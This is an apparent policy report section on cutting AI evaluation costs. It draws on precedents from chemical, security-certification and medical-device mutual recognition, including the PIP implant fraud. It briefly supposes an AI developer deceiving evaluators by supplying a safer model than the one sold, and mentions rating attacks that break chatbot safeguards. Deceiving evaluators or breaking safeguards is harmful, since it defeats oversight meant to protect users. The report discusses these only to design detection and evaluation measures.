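Shi and colleagues start every task but use software to end a run early when signs such as an agent repeating the same failed edit make success or failure seem clear. This saved 13–26% of the agents' steps on three benchmarks, and 89–97% of the predictions were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' scores changed by an average of only 1.1 percentage points. The method is less suitable for safety tests, because ending a run early might miss something harmful the agent would have done later.

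A buyer can save much more if it only needs to choose one agent from many. Srinivasan and Menzies tried successive halving, which tests every agent on a small budget, drops the lower-scoring half, and divides the next round's money among the rest. Testing 34 agents in full on SWE-bench would have cost about $5,400. With successive halving, $354 was enough to pick an acceptable agent about 80% of the time. They counted an agent as acceptable if it was within the buyer's budget and not detectably worse than the best affordable one.

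That standard is generous with only 48 tasks. One agent that met it scored 14.6 points below the leader, although it cost $34 to run instead of $171. Srinivasan and Menzies also assumed that the buyer knew the cost of each task in advance, which is rarely true.

A short test can also leave out something the buyer cares about. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial set may save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. For example, a bank that wants an agent to handle refunds gains little from a cheaper test that leaves out refund tasks.

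Most of these methods also depend on other people's results. Ndzomga's method requires knowing how many earlier agents solved each task, and Shi and colleagues trained their software on more than 21,000 past runs. An institution with a new benchmark has no such history, so before it could shorten the test, it would have to pay for many full runs or get task-by-task records from other institutions that had already run it.

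## What mutual recognition has achieved in other industries

Few institutions formally accept one another's AI tests, so the savings from doing so are hard to measure. Chemical regulators have accepted one another's safety tests since 1981, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has estimated the savings. Similar arrangements for computer security and medical devices provide better evidence of how recognition can fail.

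### How countries share chemical tests

Suppose a British laboratory tests whether a new pesticide harms fish. Under the OECD's system of Mutual Acceptance of Data, regulators in Japan and Brazil have to accept the results if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guidelines describe the method for each kind of test, and the principles cover how the laboratory prevents contamination, calibrates equipment, looks after animals and keeps records. According to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, the system includes all 38 OECD members and seven other countries.

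Acceptance is compulsory under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement. Before Britain left the EU, the MHRA Inspectorate's *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019) therefore assured British laboratories that other countries would still have to accept their data after it left. Global ACI's arrangement is weaker in this respect, since a regulator can refuse an accredited laboratory's report.

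As in a typical mutual recognition agreement, each country still decides for itself what is safe, which probably makes the system easier to join. For example, Japan could ban a pesticide because of the same fish study that Britain took as evidence that the pesticide was safe.

Each country inspects its own laboratories. Inspectors from other countries evaluate each national inspection programme every ten years, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. A regulator with doubts about a foreign laboratory can ask the authorities in the laboratory's country about it. Companies can also tell the OECD when a country rejects a study that it should have accepted.

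### How the OECD calculated the savings

The OECD's 2019 report *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimated that the whole programme saves about €309.5 million a year. The OECD still uses this figure.

| Source of savings or costs | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
| Tests of biocides, such as disinfectants, not repeated | 61.3 |
| Testing of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
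| Testing of existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| Shared format for governments' pesticide reviews | 2.2 |
| Shared format for companies' pesticide applications | 2.0 |
| Cost of running the programme | −8.4 |
| Net saving | 309.5 |

Most of the total comes from a short calculation. If companies introduce *n* products a year, spend *C* on testing each one and sell it in *m* regions, and each additional region would otherwise refuse a share *q* of the data, the saving is

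n × C × (m − 1) × q.

For pesticides, this gives

11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million.

The OECD based the 35% figure on surveys of companies. It thinks the figure is conservative, because without common methods countries would probably refuse more than a third of foreign data. That may be right, but nobody can observe what regulators would have done without the system, and the companies that answered benefit from it. If the figure were 10%, the pesticide saving would be €59 million, and at 70% it would be €414 million. The calculation also assumes that companies sell every new pesticide in all 3.5 regions.

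The estimate leaves out some large benefits. It doesn't cover medicines or count the sales companies would lose while waiting for repeated tests. A pesticide maker, for example, could miss a whole growing season. According to companies, such delays might cost about as much as the repeated tests, so counting them could nearly double the estimate.

But the estimate also leaves out some costs. It includes the OECD's own spending and the time and travel of people who take part in its meetings, but not what governments spend inspecting laboratories or what laboratories spend following the rules. Countries would probably have inspected laboratories anyway, so only part of that spending belongs in the calculation. Still, the OECD's claim that the savings are more than 35 times the costs looks too generous.

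The savings have also grown less than the headline figures suggest. The OECD's 2010 estimate was about €177 million, but it excluded biocides, which account for nearly half the increase since then. Part of the saving on new industrial chemicals comes from software and other methods that predict a chemical's effects from data on similar substances. These methods make some tests unnecessary even in the first country.

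Despite these doubts, the system very probably saves a lot of money, mainly because the tests are so expensive. It saves about €19 million on each of the 11 new pesticides a year, and about €135,000 on each of the roughly 332 new industrial chemicals. The OECD also estimates that, with the system, testing new industrial chemicals takes about 25,000 animals a year instead of 58,000.

Governments save much less money than companies do. Reviewing the data on a new pesticide takes a government about 1.95 person-years, and starting from another country's review saves just over half of that. The time saved is worth only €2.2 million a year in total, less than 1% of all savings. Nearly all the savings come from sharing data, which countries can do even if they draw different conclusions from it.

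The OECD's method also suggests that the earlier AI cost model was too optimistic. In that model, four institutions saved $108,000 on each batch of tests by accepting results, because each would otherwise have run every test itself. If the other three would have repeated only 35% of the tests, and now repeat 10% as a check, they save

3 × (0.35 − 0.10) × $40,000 = $30,000.

### Why computer security experts recognised less

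Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory examines the security of an IT product, and a national body issues a certificate. The certificate usually states an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. A higher level means the evaluation was more thorough, but the product isn't necessarily more secure. At EAL 4, for example, evaluators examine some of the source code and search harder for weaknesses than they do at EAL 2.

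Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) originally recognised one another's certificates up to Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 4. In September 2012, according to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), they agreed on a new direction, under which recognition would stop at EAL 2 unless the laboratory had evaluated the product against a collaborative protection profile. Such a profile is a set of security requirements that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product, such as a network router. Two countries objected to the EAL 2 limit.

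Negotiators then produced 17 versions of a revised agreement, which all 26 members accepted in principle, according to Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*. Products evaluated against a shared profile could still have their certificates recognised up to EAL 4. Members ratified the agreement on 8 September 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. (This BSI is Germany's cybersecurity authority, not the British standards company.)

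The members wanted recognition to rest on a level that all of them could achieve, according to the CCRA Management Committee's *ビジョンステートメント*, a Japanese version of the vision statement. Boswell (2012), an evaluator at a British laboratory, called the change a "Retreat to EAL2" in *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations*. Boswell named consistency between countries, laboratories and individual evaluations as a general problem that mattered more as more countries issued certificates. EAL 4 might not mean quite the same thing for a smart card as for a larger product.

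Gerald Krummeck, who ran a German laboratory, concluded that some countries no longer trusted others' certificates. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), he argued that more detailed requirements wouldn't restore that trust. Products differ too much for a checklist to cover them, so an evaluator needs the kind of judgement a doctor uses to make a diagnosis. Krummeck accepted that two competent evaluators might reach different verdicts, provided each explained the reasons well enough for someone else to review them.

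A reader of that post attributed the change to slow evaluations, saying that some products were no longer on sale by the time they were certified. Both explanations could be true. Neither Boswell nor Krummeck compares two laboratories' verdicts on the same product, so their accounts are better evidence of lost trust among members than of how often evaluators disagreed.

Writing the shared profiles took time. In August 2013, the official website listed 119 protection profiles, none of them collaborative (atsec, 2013). atsec, itself a laboratory, blamed the arrangement's failures on vague requirements for evaluators' competence and weak oversight. It stood to benefit from this argument, since stricter requirements would favour experienced laboratories, but shared profiles alone would not have fixed either problem.

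Profiles appeared later, and they can be very specific. The ND iTC, the group responsible for network devices, publishes mandatory instructions on what evaluators should test and how deeply, intended to make results comparable and repeatable.

Smart cards were an exception to the retreat because specialists had already developed a common way of judging attacks on them. They rate how difficult an attack is by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design and number of sample cards it requires. Manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies discuss examples together, which helps them give consistent ratings. They also have to revise the ratings regularly and account for new attacks.

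This is probably the closest precedent for red teaming AI models. Two evaluators who break a chatbot's safeguards could rate the attack by the hours, skill and number of attempts it took, and compare their ratings across a set of known attacks. Until their ratings agree reasonably well, a government would have little reason to accept one evaluator's "hard to break" as equivalent to another's.

The arrangement also lets a country accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus joined on those terms in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria portal's *News and Events*. A small country without an AI institute could similarly use other members' results, though it would depend on them to notice mistakes.

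### One audit for five medical regulators

Medical device regulators share inspections of factories as well as tests of products. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit can serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators started a pilot in 2014 and the full programme in 2017. A private organisation that they have assessed visits the manufacturer every year in a three-year cycle and checks its quality system against the rules of each participating country where the manufacturer sells.

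Each regulator still decides how to use the report. Canada has required the programme's certificate for all but the lowest-risk devices since 2019. The US FDA can use the audit instead of a routine inspection, but it sends its own inspectors if it suspects a particular problem.

Good counts of audits before and after the programme are hard to find, but a hypothetical example illustrates its effect. If five regulators would each have visited a factory once in three years, the programme replaces those five visits with three. A company that sells only in the United States might have had one visit in that time and would now get three. The programme therefore helps companies that sell in several member countries much more than those that sell in one. Counting certificates would not show how many audits it had prevented.

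### The certificate that missed a fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, certified PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the EU. PIP secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants had ruptured. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

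TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a case brought by a German patient. The firm announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records might have revealed the industrial silicone. Other EU countries had to let in products with the certificate, so recognition spread the effects of this failure.

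The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and warned the company about serious faults in the manufacture of its saline implants. The warning was a reason to look more closely at PIP, though it didn't reveal the silicone fraud. PIP still kept its European certificate for another decade.

The court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the rules. National courts then had to decide who was liable. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

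The EU tightened its rules in 2013 and again in a regulation adopted in 2017. Certifiers must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. National authorities and experts from other countries jointly assess the certifiers, and manufacturers must have enough financial cover for possible claims. These reforms address the main weaknesses exposed by the PIP case, although fraud could still go undetected for years between unannounced visits.

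An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by giving evaluators a better or safer model than the one it sells. A surprise inspection would be much cheaper in this case, because the evaluator could open an ordinary customer account on a date the developer doesn't know, rerun some of the questions, and compare the answers with those from the official test.

### Whether recognition increases trade

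Companies that don't have to repeat tests may start selling in more countries, and estimates of testing costs don't include this benefit. Preliminary OECD research found more trade in chemicals under agreements that include mutual recognition and common rules. The OECD puts the average cost of technical barriers to trade in chemicals at 9.3% of the product's value. Repeated testing is only one of these barriers, so ending it would save less than that.

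Economists outside the OECD have found similar effects. Baller's 2007 study for the World Bank found that recognition agreements made countries more likely to export to one another and increased how much they traded. Chen and Mattoo found in 2008 that such agreements generally promoted trade, but those with restrictive rules of origin increased trade between members at the expense of imports from elsewhere. An AI agreement with a similar rule might accept an American laboratory's tests of American models but not its tests of a Chinese model such as DeepSeek V4.

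These studies are decent evidence that recognition increases trade, but weaker evidence of how much, because governments tend to sign agreements with countries whose products they already buy and whose laboratories they already trust. The studies also don't measure how many tests companies avoided, so nobody can use them to calculate how much recognition would save per AI evaluation.

### How AI testing compares

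The older schemes suggest five conditions that make it safer to rely on another institution's result:

| Condition | Evidence from older schemes | AI testing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | PIP's certificate was misleading because the company had changed the filling | Partial | Open-weight files stay the same, but developers can change hosted models |
| Agreed method | Chemicals have Test Guidelines, while computer security experts limited recognition where they lacked a shared profile | Partial | Testers can fix the settings for simple benchmarks, but have no settled method for red teaming or agents |
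| Known uncertainty | Smart card experts compare their ratings of known attacks to keep them consistent | Partial | Testers can calculate sampling error, but have hardly measured variation between institutions |
| Inspection | Foreign inspectors evaluate each country's chemical inspection programme, and medical certifiers now make surprise visits | Absent | No laboratory seems to have ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for testing the most capable language models |
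| Liability | Courts had to decide whether PIP's certifier was responsible | Partial | EU law makes developers responsible for their systems, but someone who relies on an evaluator's mistaken score may have no clear claim against the evaluator |
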